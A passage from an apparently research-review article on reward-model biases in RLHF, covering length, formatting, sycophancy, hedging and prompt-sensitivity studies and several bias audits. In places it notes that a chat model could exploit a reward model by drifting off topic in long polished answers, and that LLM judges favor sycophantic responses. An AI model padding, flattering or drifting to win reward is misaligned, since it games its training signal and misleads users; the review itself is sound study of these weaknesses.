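where p is the probability that each copy gives to the correct label. The result is in bits. When either response is equally likely to win, perfect predictions would score 1 bit. A predictor that is always 65% confident, and is right 65% of the time, would score about 0.066. The measure depends on the model, since a text can contain information that a small model fails to extract.

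| Input | SHP | HH-RLHF, helpful part |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.117 | – |
| Length difference only | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Everything, beyond what length provides | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Everything, with lengths made equal | 0.031 | – |

In SHP, the length difference alone provides more than half of what T5-base can learn from the full input. In HH-RLHF it provides roughly a third, if we estimate the total by adding the figure for length to the figure for everything else. In SHP, those two figures add up to 0.135, more than the 0.117 for the full input, perhaps because the model can use a length difference more easily when it is given explicitly.

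Zhang and colleagues made the lengths equal by repeating the shorter response until it matched the longer one. The usable information in SHP then fell by almost three-quarters. Some of that drop may have come from the repetition itself, which makes a text look odd.

They also removed all SHP pairs in which one response was at least about twice as long as the other, which left 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. They then trained a Mistral chat model on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization. Compared with training on all the pairs, this lowered the model's accuracy at predicting preferences in the test set by only 0.11%, but it cut the average length of its answers from 109 words to 57.

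These results show that a response-only feature can predict a substantial part of the labels. Longer comments may contain more detail, so the results don't establish that people like length for its own sake. T5-base is much smaller than current reward models, which can extract more from the text and may depend less on length.

An average over a dataset can hide preferences that vary with the topic. Across SHP, the rarity of the words in a response provided only 0.006 bits of information about people's preferences, below the 0.01 that Zhang and colleagues treated as meaningful. It provided more than 0.01 bits in some forums that call for specialist knowledge, including those for science and car questions.

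### Giving a reward model the wrong prompt

Mao and colleagues tested how much a reward model depends on the prompt by swapping prompts while keeping each pair of responses fixed. They used QRM-Llama3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, and two of its training datasets. For each pair, they calculated the reward gap under the recorded prompt and under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. With the random prompts, the reward gaps stayed centered near their original values.

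On average, then, the correct prompt contributed little to the gap. But the model had already seen these pairs and may have memorized which response won, so new pairs could give a different result. The result is also an average over random prompts, and individual prompts can still shift a gap considerably. Most random prompts are irrelevant to both responses, so the test doesn't show what happens when a new prompt makes the other response more appropriate.

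Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reported a seemingly opposite result. They used six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters to score each response individually, under its own prompt and under four random prompts from HelpSteer2. The correct prompt gave the highest of the five scores for 88% to 99% of responses, depending on the model, compared with 20% expected by chance. A random prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average.

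A statistical model separated the effects of the response, the prompt and the match between them. The match between a response and its own prompt had the largest effect, at 4 to 18 times that of the response. Replacing every response with the same polite stock reply removed the original prompts' advantage over random prompts, so the advantage did not arise simply because the original prompts earn high scores with any reply.

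Both results can hold if a reward model strongly penalizes irrelevant answers but separates two relevant answers mostly by features of the responses. This is an inference, since the two studies used different reward models and neither applied both tests. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do point out that any change in score shared by the two responses cancels out in tests based on reward gaps. In the invented example below, the wrong prompt lowers each response's score by six points.

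| | Own prompt | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Score of response A | 5 | −1 |
| Score of response B | 4 | −2 |
| Reward gap | 1 | 1 |

Each response's score changes by six points depending on whether it matches the prompt, but the two responses differ by only one point under either prompt. Because this reward gap stays the same, a prompt-swap test would classify it as entirely prompt-free. The penalty for irrelevance is part of t(x, y), but it cancels when the two responses are compared, as c(x) does.

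A reward model like this would easily detect an answer to the wrong question. In RLHF, however, it mostly compares answers to the same question, and a competent chat model rarely answers off topic. Exploitable bias therefore depends on how the reward model ranks relevant answers, and a large penalty for random prompts is little evidence of that.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came closer to this case with prompts that were related to the original but asked for something else. These prompts lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations, so the reward models' scores depend on more than the general subject. But this test also measured single scores, and the reward gap between two responses would not change if both lost the same amount.

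The penalty for a wrong prompt also depends on how a reward model is trained. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs in several ways. A random prompt lowered scores by about 2.0 standard deviations after Bradley–Terry training and by about 2.8 after training on the numerical ratings. This fits the argument by Mao and colleagues that pairwise training does little to make a network use the prompt. The Bradley–Terry models still showed a sizable penalty, though they were never trained on mismatched prompts, probably because the underlying language model had already learned something about which replies fit which requests.

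### Recovering the prompt from the response

If a response contains information about its prompt, one can train a model to reconstruct the prompt from the response and use the error to measure how well the two fit. Lu and colleagues did this in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They first reduced each response to 192 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a text by a small number of active features. From these features, a linear formula predicted the prompt's internal representation in a Llama language model. The error is the squared distance between the predicted and real representations, and a low error indicates that the response is close to its prompt.

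The training set had 20,000 prompts, each with four responses, three of which came from different language models. Responses to the same prompt should share its intent but differ in style, so a decoder that has to predict one prompt from all four should learn to ignore style.

To test this, Lu and colleagues took 300 preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the chosen responses while preserving the facts. Half of the rewrites were longer and half were more sycophantic. The table shows how often the decoder's error was lower for the chosen response than for its rewrite, and how often it was lower for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

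| Type of pair | Chosen against rewrite | Chosen against rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 86% | 53% |
| Math | 93% | 47% |
| Safety | 84% | 46% |
| All | 87.7% | 48.7% |

Using several responses per prompt helped. With only one, the decoder beat the rewrites 79.3% of the time, and quadrupling the number of prompts raised this only to 83.3%. The 87.7% comes from the best-performing stage of training, so it may be slightly optimistic. It is also unclear how much of the decoder's success comes from recognizing length or flattery. A rewrite in a neutral style would show whether any rewording by GPT-4o-mini raises the error.

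The 48.7% accuracy on chosen and rejected responses is indistinguishable from chance, since the margin of error for 300 pairs is about 6 points. In these pairs, the response that is easier to trace back to its prompt is not noticeably more likely to be the preferred one. We would expect this if both responses were usually on topic. Lu and colleagues conclude that the decoder provides information that the preference labels don't.

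The decoder detects what a response is about, but human choices can depend on the prompt in many other ways, so this figure does not show that people ignore the prompt. This is clearest in the math pairs, where the decoder was right only 47% of the time. Which solution is correct depends entirely on the problem, but a wrong solution can be about the same problem as a correct one. In safety pairs, the better response is often a refusal, which may resemble the request less than a harmful answer does.

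Lu and colleagues then added the decoder's error, s, to the training loss of a reward model:

−log σ([r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)] + k · [s(chosen) − s(rejected)]).

The constant k sets the strength of the added term. The term is negative when the chosen response has the lower error, so the reward model must produce a larger gap to reach the same loss, while a smaller gap is enough when the chosen response has the higher error. Training therefore puts more weight on pairs in which people preferred the response closer to the prompt.

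They trained Gemma models on 70,000 preference pairs and compared them with ordinary reward models and with RRM. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, ordinary | 83.2% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% |
| 9 billion parameters, RRM | 85.9% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% |
| 9 billion parameters, with decoder | 86.8% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
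| 2 billion parameters, ordinary | 72.5% | 54.8% | 83.2% | 66.2% |
| 2 billion parameters, RRM | 75.5% | 57.2% | 68.9% | 79.5% |
| 2 billion parameters, with decoder | 74.5% | 59.0% | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The decoder improved overall accuracy at both model sizes, although RRM did better than the decoder at the smaller size. Safety accuracy fell at both sizes, even though Lu and colleagues switched off the added term for the most extreme pairs, about 7% of the training data for the larger model. They attribute the fall to harmful requests, where a good response must differ from what the user wants. When the larger model selected the best of eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the raw win rate stayed at 41.0%.

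Lu and colleagues' final test used smaller departures from the topic. They produced a longer version of each chosen response, a shortened version of that, and another long version that drifted slightly from the question while staying fluent and polite. On helpfulness prompts, the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model favored the long version over the short one about 75% of the time, which they interpret as length bias. For the model trained with the decoder, the figure was 52%. The ordinary model favored the on-topic long version over the drifting one exactly 50% of the time, and the decoder raised this to 64%. A reward model can thus fail to penalize mild drift, even if it would heavily penalize an answer to an unrelated question. A chat model scored by the ordinary model could drift from the question in a long, polished answer and lose little reward.

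## Do people reward the same features in every dataset?

Features of the responses alone predict much of what people choose, but those features may differ between datasets. To compare their seven datasets, Movva and colleagues used a method that doesn't require researchers to choose the features in advance.

### Extracting features from pairs

The method subtracts the embedding of one response from the embedding of the other, which removes whatever the two responses have in common. A sparse autoencoder, the type of network that Lu and colleagues used to describe single responses, then compresses the difference into 32 features. About four of these are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of it and negative if response B does. Each dataset has its own autoencoder and so its own features.

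These features are at first only numbers, so a language model names each one by reading five pairs with large values and briefly describing how the responses differ, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the description only if its judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features per dataset pass this test. The average correlation is only 0.33, so the descriptions are a rough guide to what the features measure.

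The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ).

Here z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count, so β describes how the feature relates to people's choices when length is held constant. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate. For example, +20 points could mean that a response wins 60% of the time when it has more of the feature than the other response and 40% when it has less. These are correlations, so an annotator may not have cared about the feature at all, but a reward model can still learn to reward it.

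Together, the features predict choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model, but the gap varies widely between datasets. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote, the features reach 0.700 and the reward model 0.716. On HH-RLHF, the figures are 0.587 and 0.789. A short list of response features therefore achieves nearly all of the reward model's improvement over chance on LMArena, but less than a third of it on HH-RLHF. The remainder may come partly from judgments that depend on the prompt, such as whether an answer is correct.

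Movva and colleagues checked the features against the reasons annotators had written for 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment. At least one of the four active features matched the stated reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

### What a dataset can measure and what its annotators express

Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the responses in a dataset, and an expressed preference if it also predicts the labels. The autoencoder finds measurable preferences without labels, so a developer can check whether the responses differ in the intended ways before paying annotators to label them.

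Even a strong expressed preference can be misleading. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasize environmental sustainability lose 34 points, one of the largest effects in the dataset. The examples suggest that annotators disliked these responses because they brought up sustainability when the user hadn't asked about it. A user who asks for stylish outfits for a formal event gets a lecture on renting clothes, and a beginner who wants to build a website is told about hosting with renewable energy. The model that wrote the responses did this because it had instructions to express diverse values. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political center or on the left.

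The annotators were probably penalizing irrelevance, which depends on the prompt. However, a reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks how to cut household emissions.

### Shared preferences and reversals

People prefer direct, on-topic answers in most of the datasets, though the descriptions of this feature differ slightly. Concrete suggestions gain 36 points in Community Alignment, informative answers gain 44 over refusals and brief acknowledgments in PRISM, and direct advice gains 7 over clarifying questions in HH-RLHF.

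Structured formatting gains 19 points on LMArena, while prose in place of lists loses 48 in Community Alignment. In PRISM, a feature described as a single high-level response without lists gains 5 points, but it probably combines formatting with something else, because two other analyses found that people preferred lists there. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), a language model applied simple rules to preference pairs. Choosing the response with a numbered list matched the human choice in 72% of the PRISM pairs where the rule applied, and in 62% on Chatbot Arena. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) also found higher ratings in PRISM for responses with lists and headings.

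Small effects in these feature lists need the same kind of caution. On Reddit, a feature described as a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote gains 29 points, while a similar one, described as a detailed response of several sentences, loses 10.

Movva and colleagues compared datasets on the same features by choosing 12 fairly general descriptions and having a language model judge which response in a pair better fitted each description. They used 10,000 pairs per dataset. The first three rows of the table come from that comparison. The last row combines features that the autoencoders found separately, including one from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

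| Feature | Favored in | Disfavored in |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone | Reddit, LMArena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Complying with harmful requests | LMArena | HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF |

On LMArena, responses that refuse a request lose 31 points, the largest effect there. In the pairs with the highest values of this feature, one response correctly refuses a toxic request and the other often complies, and voters overwhelmingly choose the one that complies. Responses that avoid sexual descriptions lose 14 points, even when all pairs with an explicit refusal are excluded. But in HH-RLHF, responses that engage with a violent or illegal request lose 14 points, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, responses that fulfill a harmful request lose 34.

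One plausible reason is that LMArena visitors vote on answers to their own requests, so someone who asks for explicit content also judges the refusal.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a later toolkit from the group behind *Inverse Constitutional AI*, also found both shared and dataset-specific preferences. It used a language model to mark which response in each pair was more verbose, polite, confident and so on, then compared these marks with the human choices. Both LMArena and PRISM annotators tended to choose verbose, confident and factually correct responses. PRISM annotators also favored politeness and disliked casual language.

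### Hedging

Whether people reward hedging depends on what the hedge replaces. The table shows the relevant features that Movva and colleagues found in each dataset. Tulu 3, the seventh dataset, has no clear hedging feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
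| PRISM | Uncertainty instead of an answer | −10 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Reddit | Definitive answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Hedging and tentative language instead of assertive statements | +3 |

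The PKU-SafeRLHF figures are weak evidence, because only 7 of that dataset's 16 features significantly predict the labels. In the other datasets, people tend to reject responses that express uncertainty instead of answering. This may be because a response that says "I'm not sure" and stops is less useful, rather than because people dislike uncertainty itself. Community Alignment annotators were almost indifferent to responses that gave a conditional recommendation.

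PRISM annotators, who discussed contested subjects such as abortion and religion, penalized responses that asserted definitive opinions. They also penalized responses that declined to express an opinion on controversial topics, by 14 points. *Inverse Constitutional AI* found a similar difference between datasets. A rule that chose the response with a definitive stance and no nuance matched 57% of relevant choices on Chatbot Arena but 49% on PRISM. A rule that chose neutrality over information matched 41% on Chatbot Arena and 58% on PRISM.

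Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid all uncertainty, although the annotators may only have wanted an answer where one was possible. A reward model could therefore reward confidence regardless of the prompt, even if people want confidence on factual questions and balance on political ones.

### Tasks, responses and annotators

A reversal between datasets doesn't establish that a preference depends on the prompt, because the reversal could also come from differences between the people judging. LMArena voters might like jokes whatever the prompt, while HH-RLHF annotators dislike them whatever the prompt. Alternatively, the same people might enjoy a joke in casual conversation and dislike one in medical advice, in which case the preference would depend on the prompt.

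Comparing the seven datasets can't separate these explanations, because the datasets differ in several ways at once. Reddit's responses are comments by forum users, and its labels come from upvotes. PRISM's participants are paid crowdworkers, and the researchers steered many of their conversations towards values and controversial topics. Studies that hold some of these factors fixed provide better evidence.

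The MultiPref dataset holds the prompts and responses fixed while varying the annotators. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of 10,000 pairs of responses. The table shows how strongly three traits predicted the annotators' choices, according to Findeis and colleagues. A strength of 0 means no relationship. If the responses in every pair differed in a trait, a strength of 0.3 would mean that annotators chose the response with more of it 65% of the time.

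| Annotators | More verbose | More structured formatting | More formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, two sets | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.10, 0.11 |
| Non-experts, two sets | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.12, 0.13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

All the annotator groups favored the same traits, but experts had the weakest preferences and GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and language models may rely more on simple rules of thumb. No trait differed by more than 0.08 between groups, and the traits that differed most did not change direction. Expertise therefore seems unlikely to explain why tone preferences reverse between LMArena and PRISM. Other differences between people could still matter, and a group's average can hide opposing tastes within it.

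Chen and colleagues instead followed the same people across different requests. In PRISM, 1,396 participants used a 100-point scale to rate up to four responses to the opening prompt of each conversation. Some conversations were about the participant's values, some were about a controversial topic, and others had no set subject. The analysis compared responses to the same prompt and adjusted for which language model wrote each one and where it appeared on the screen.

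A response one standard deviation longer than average earned 5.56 more points, with its other measured features held constant. Similarity to the prompt added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93. Refusals and statements such as "as an AI" subtracted 2.14.

These weights changed with the request. In conversations about controversial topics, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher and the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller. Longer prompts also increased the weight on length. The shifts in the length weight are small compared with its average of 5.56, so people seem to favor longer responses in general, but by an amount that depends on the request. In the reward equation, length therefore contributes to both u(y) and t(x, y).

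The source of the responses matters too. In later turns of the PRISM conversations, participants chose between two responses from the same language model, and the weight on length was only 1.84 points. Some of the apparent reward for length in the first turn may therefore come from other differences between the models' answers, such as how much useful detail they contain. Later turns also differ from the first in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the response source.

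### Context that reverses a choice

Stating the context explicitly is a more direct way to find out whether a preference depends on it. The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it should apply under all conceivable circumstances. Pitis and colleagues borrow the term to argue that many, perhaps most, preference labels record judgments that aren't basic. A doctor and a patient may need different answers to the same medical question, and good etiquette advice may differ between countries. If the prompt leaves out such facts about the user, annotators have to assume them, and a reward model can learn those assumptions.

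People can follow such context easily when it is stated. In the dataset of reversible choices that includes the two pineapple pizza essays, a person agreed with the intended choice on 97 of 100 examples when shown the one-sentence criteria, and on 95 of 100 when shown a short scenario instead.

Pitis and colleagues also added deliberately perverse instructions to real Chatbot Arena pairs. One was to give poor responses higher ratings because the user was looking for bad examples. A model that followed this instruction would usually disagree with the original human choice. The table shows how often three models agreed with the human choice.

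| Model | No added context | Told to favor poor responses |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters | 77% | 72% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72% | 39% |

The two smaller models barely changed their choices, even though the instruction called for the opposite ones. Their judgments were therefore less sensitive to context than a person's would be, as we would expect from a large prompt-free component. GPT-4 Turbo did reverse many of its choices, so not all language models are this insensitive. The instruction is very different from an ordinary request, and UltraRM's training may not have included anything similar.

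### Do a few preferences cover most people?

Preferences that vary with the task might still be combinations of a few common ones. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) report that 21 preference categories capture more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals". They compare the result to eigenfaces, a small set of standard faces that a program can combine to approximate most real ones.

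The researchers started with 18,319 English, single-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For each one, they gave GPT-4o both responses and the user's choice, and it proposed the most likely stylistic reasons for that choice. This produced 4,469 distinct labels, such as "conciseness". GPT-4o then grouped similar labels into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the comparisons.

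The 89% is the share of the 4,469 labels that fall into these 21 categories. It doesn't measure how much people differ. Measuring that would require many choices from each person and an estimate of how much each category matters to them. Eigenfaces, by contrast, are directions of measured variation between faces. The labels may also underrepresent non-stylistic reasons, because the prompt asked for stylistic ones.

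Clarity is the most common category, applying to 48% of comparisons, followed by thoroughness at 39% and accuracy at 29%. Conciseness applies to 15%. Thoroughness and conciseness often conflict, so people who use the same categories can still disagree about which response is better.

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the categories on 50 people, who each read 20 comparisons and guessed why the original user had chosen the winner. They could select more than one of six options: GPT-4o's reason for that comparison, four reasons from other comparisons, and "other reason(s)". The four reasons from other comparisons came from the same category and topic, the same topic, the same category, or anywhere in the data. People selected GPT-4o's reason for the comparison more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8% of the time.

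Vodrahalli and colleagues tested whether the categories also work within a topic by comparing reasons from the right category and topic with random reasons from the same topic. Both people and language models chose the reasons from the right category more often. The categories are therefore meaningful in many kinds of conversation. However, participants were judging whether a reason sounded plausible for someone else's choice, and a vague reason such as clarity is plausible for almost any good answer.

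The importance of each category also changed with the topic. For computer science questions, GPT-4o mostly attributed choices to accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, and hardly ever to humor. In conversations about the arts and humanities, it cited engagement, originality and humor much more often. The study provides better evidence that the same categories can describe preferences across topics than that those categories matter equally in each topic.

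### Differences between people

Annotators can disagree for reasons other than error. *Diverging Preferences* sorts the sources of disagreement in human-labeled datasets into four broad classes: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors.

Community Alignment has enough labels per annotator to estimate how much individuals differ on a single feature. Movva and colleagues assumed that each annotator has a personal value of β and that these values follow a bell curve. For prose instead of lists, the average is −0.37 and the standard deviation is 0.42, by far the widest spread of any feature. A bell curve with those values puts about 19% of annotators above zero, close to the reported estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. That estimate depends on the assumed bell curve and isn't a count of people.

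For direct, concrete suggestions, the average is 0.39 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the same calculation gives only about 4% of annotators with the opposite preference. By these estimates, the preference for direct answers is much closer to universal across people than the preference for lists.

Demographic groups account for little of the variation, so even a statistically reliable difference between groups can be little help in predicting one person's preferences. In Community Alignment, the preference for prose or lists differs detectably by age, education and gender. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, reports that people's judging styles are stable across unrelated comparisons, but that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation.

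Chen and colleagues also found stable individual differences in PRISM, especially in how much people reward length. Participants who had asked for shorter responses in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Participants' answers to a general survey about what they wanted from an AI did not predict how much weight they gave length.

Knowing these differences improved predictions very little. In PRISM, the most useful personal information raised accuracy on new choices by 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model of everyone's choices raised it by 1.11. Participants had a median of six conversations, which is too few to estimate individual tastes well. In Community Alignment, learning each annotator's taste for prose or lists from 16 conversations raised the AUC by up to 1.1%. A reward model fitted to everyone can therefore predict choices nearly as well on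 average as a personalized one, while consistently favoring a format that a minority of users dislike.

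## Which biases do audits of reward models find?

Researchers who audit reward models use at least three standards for what a model ought to match, and a preference can be a bias by one standard but not by another. For example, a reward model that favors lists because most annotators do matches its labels, but it will disappoint some users.

### Three standards

Under the human-choice standard, a reward model is biased if it favors a feature more or less often than people do when they judge the same responses.

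The instruction standard compares labels with the instructions or principles that should have guided them. Labels are biased if they favor a feature that the instructions treat as a fault or irrelevant.

The quality standard compares reward models and people alike with an independent measure, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

Suppose annotators pick the longer of two equally accurate answers 70% of the time, although their instructions list padding as a fault. A reward model that picks the longer answer in the same pairs has no bias by the human-choice standard, but the labels fail the instruction standard. By the quality standard, the result depends on the test. A test made of equally accurate pairs will find a bias, because accuracy can't justify the model's preference for longer answers. But if the model rewards accuracy more than length, it will still rank short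 correct answers above long wrong ones, and a test made of those pairs will find no bias.

The fix also depends on which standard a reward model fails. Better training on the same labels can help a model that exaggerates people's tastes, but not one trained on labels that contradict the instructions.

### When a preference for length is reasonable

Longer answers often contain detail that people want. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, developed a method for removing length bias, but they concede that human preferences may depend on length, partly because users sometimes ask for detail.

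People chose the longer response in 58% of the test pairs, which come from HH-RLHF. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B predicted the human choice in 80.7% of pairs where people chose the longer response, and in 56.9% where they chose the shorter one. Any model that uses imperfect evidence well would show some gap, because the longer response is the better guess when other signs are unclear. But the modified reward model narrowed the gap to 73.6% against 65.7%, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.8%. A model can therefore predict the labels almost as well while relying less on length.

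Zhao and colleagues also found that the reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens (short pieces of text), then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. This is roughly what we would expect if people want enough detail but don't care much about length beyond that.

### Why one-feature edits are hard to make

Long responses may also contain more detail than short ones, so an audit that only compares their average scores can't isolate the effect of length. Researchers therefore build counterfactual pairs, usually by telling a language model to rewrite a response with more or less of one feature and to change nothing else. The language model often makes other changes, such as correcting typos or shifting the tone.

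Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, address this by rewriting each response twice. The first rewrite changes the feature and the second changes it back. They then compare the two rewrites with each other and leave out the original:

effect of the feature = r(x, rewrite with the feature) − r(x, rewrite without it).

To test the method, the researchers added typos to movie reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter shouldn't affect the reward. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the result scored −5.6. Comparing these two texts would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the corrected version to begin with a vowel again. This second rewrite kept the correct spelling and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated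 effect of zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative.

The unintended changes are sure to cancel only if they do not depend on the direction of the edit and their effect on the reward is additive with that of the feature. Edits to length may violate the first condition, because lengthening a text means inventing material and shortening it means deciding what to drop.

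Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than a comparison of average scores had suggested. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

### Five features compared with human choices

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to audit five features by the human-choice standard. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the edits work as follows:

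- **Length:** the response makes the same points in many more words.
- **Structure:** a numbered list replaces a sentence of prose.
- **Jargon:** "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis".
- **Sycophancy:** the response praises the question and validates the user's view.
- **Vagueness:** the response touches on many benefits and explains none.

The tests for length, structure and jargon used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy test used 100 generated questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is just lazy. The vagueness test used 100 questions about research on language technology. GPT-4o wrote all the responses and rewrites. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and had all been trained on the Skywork collection, which combines several public preference datasets.

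Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers recruited annotators through Prolific for four of the features, but judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise.

Let mᵢ be 1 if the reward model favors the edited response in pair i, and hᵢ be 1 if most people do. Otherwise, each is 0. The two measures, over N pairs, are

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ and miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|.

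Human skew is the same average with hᵢ in place of mᵢ. A reward model can favor a feature about as often as people do but in different pairs. Suppose there are ten pairs, and the model favors the jargon version in pairs 1 to 6 while people favor it in pairs 5 to 8. The model's skew is 60% and the human skew is 40%. They disagree on pairs 1 to 4, 7 and 8, so miscalibration is 60%. If people had favored jargon in pairs 1 to 4 instead, the skews would still be 60% and 40%, but miscalibration would be only 20%.

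| Feature | Skew of reward models | Human skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | About 15% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below human | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Above 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Above 50% |

The average miscalibration was 39.4%, from which the limit for length follows.

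Structure has the highest skew but the lowest miscalibration, because people also prefer the structured version. The reward models favor jargon less than half the time, but more than twice as often as people do. If the models and people chose independently at those two rates, they would disagree on 48.5% of pairs. They actually disagree on more than 50%, so the reward models are no better than chance at predicting when people will accept jargon.

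People preferred the shorter version in most pairs, although several earlier studies found that people favor longer responses. The edit was supposed to add words without changing anything else, so this result fits the view that people usually want the detail in a long answer.

The human judgments are noisy, which inflates miscalibration. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing at random between two options would average 75%. The rate was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. The comparison is rough because annotators could also answer "tie", but many of these majorities may be close to random, and no reward model could match random majorities well. The agreement rate was higher for vagueness, at 85.7%, although those judges knew what the study was about.

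The study also tested the chat models GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. They chose the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 Skywork pairs to see whether the biases could come from the training data. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn to favor both features from these imbalances.

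For jargon, the reward models' skew of 47.5% is closer to the rate in the training labels than to the 20.9% among the new annotators. The result of comparing the models with human choices therefore depends on which people and which pairs are used. In ordinary data, the response with more jargon may also be the more expert one, but the edited pairs are meant to remove that advantage.

On the edited pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data.

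### Setting a feature against quality

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which tests whether a feature can make a worse response win. The benchmark covers 12 biases in four groups: superficial quality, context, presentation and identity. It also separates biases from errors. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it can't do the arithmetic has made an error, while one that accepts 7 because the answer sounds confident has a bias.

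The benchmark starts from pairs that people have already judged. For the superficial features, a language model removes the feature from the chosen response and adds it to the rejected one. A stronger model then judges the new pair, and the researchers discard it if the result no longer matches the human label. The bias sensitivity rate is

(pairs judged correctly before the edit but wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before the edit).

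Nine of the 12 biases apply to reward models, which score one response at a time. The table gives sensitivity rates for four of the seven reward models, each with about eight billion parameters.

| Reward model | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Sycophancy | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Llama) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama) | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
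| AllenAI (Llama Instruct) | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| GRM (Llama) | 21.4% | 50.2% | 28.1% | 16.6% | 23.0% |

Formatting is one of the strongest biases in this audit, although structure showed the smallest gap from human judgment in the earlier study. Both audits included the older Skywork model. The results are compatible because people can prefer a list when two answers have the same content, but not prefer a worse answer that has a list. However, Zhou and colleagues did not ask people to judge the edited pairs. If people also switched to the well-formatted response, the reward model would meet the human-choice standard and fail only the quality standard.

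Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor predictor of these biases. Before the edits, the AllenAI model was right on 83.1% of pairs and Skywork V2 on 83.0%, but the AllenAI model's sensitivity rate was twice Skywork V2's.

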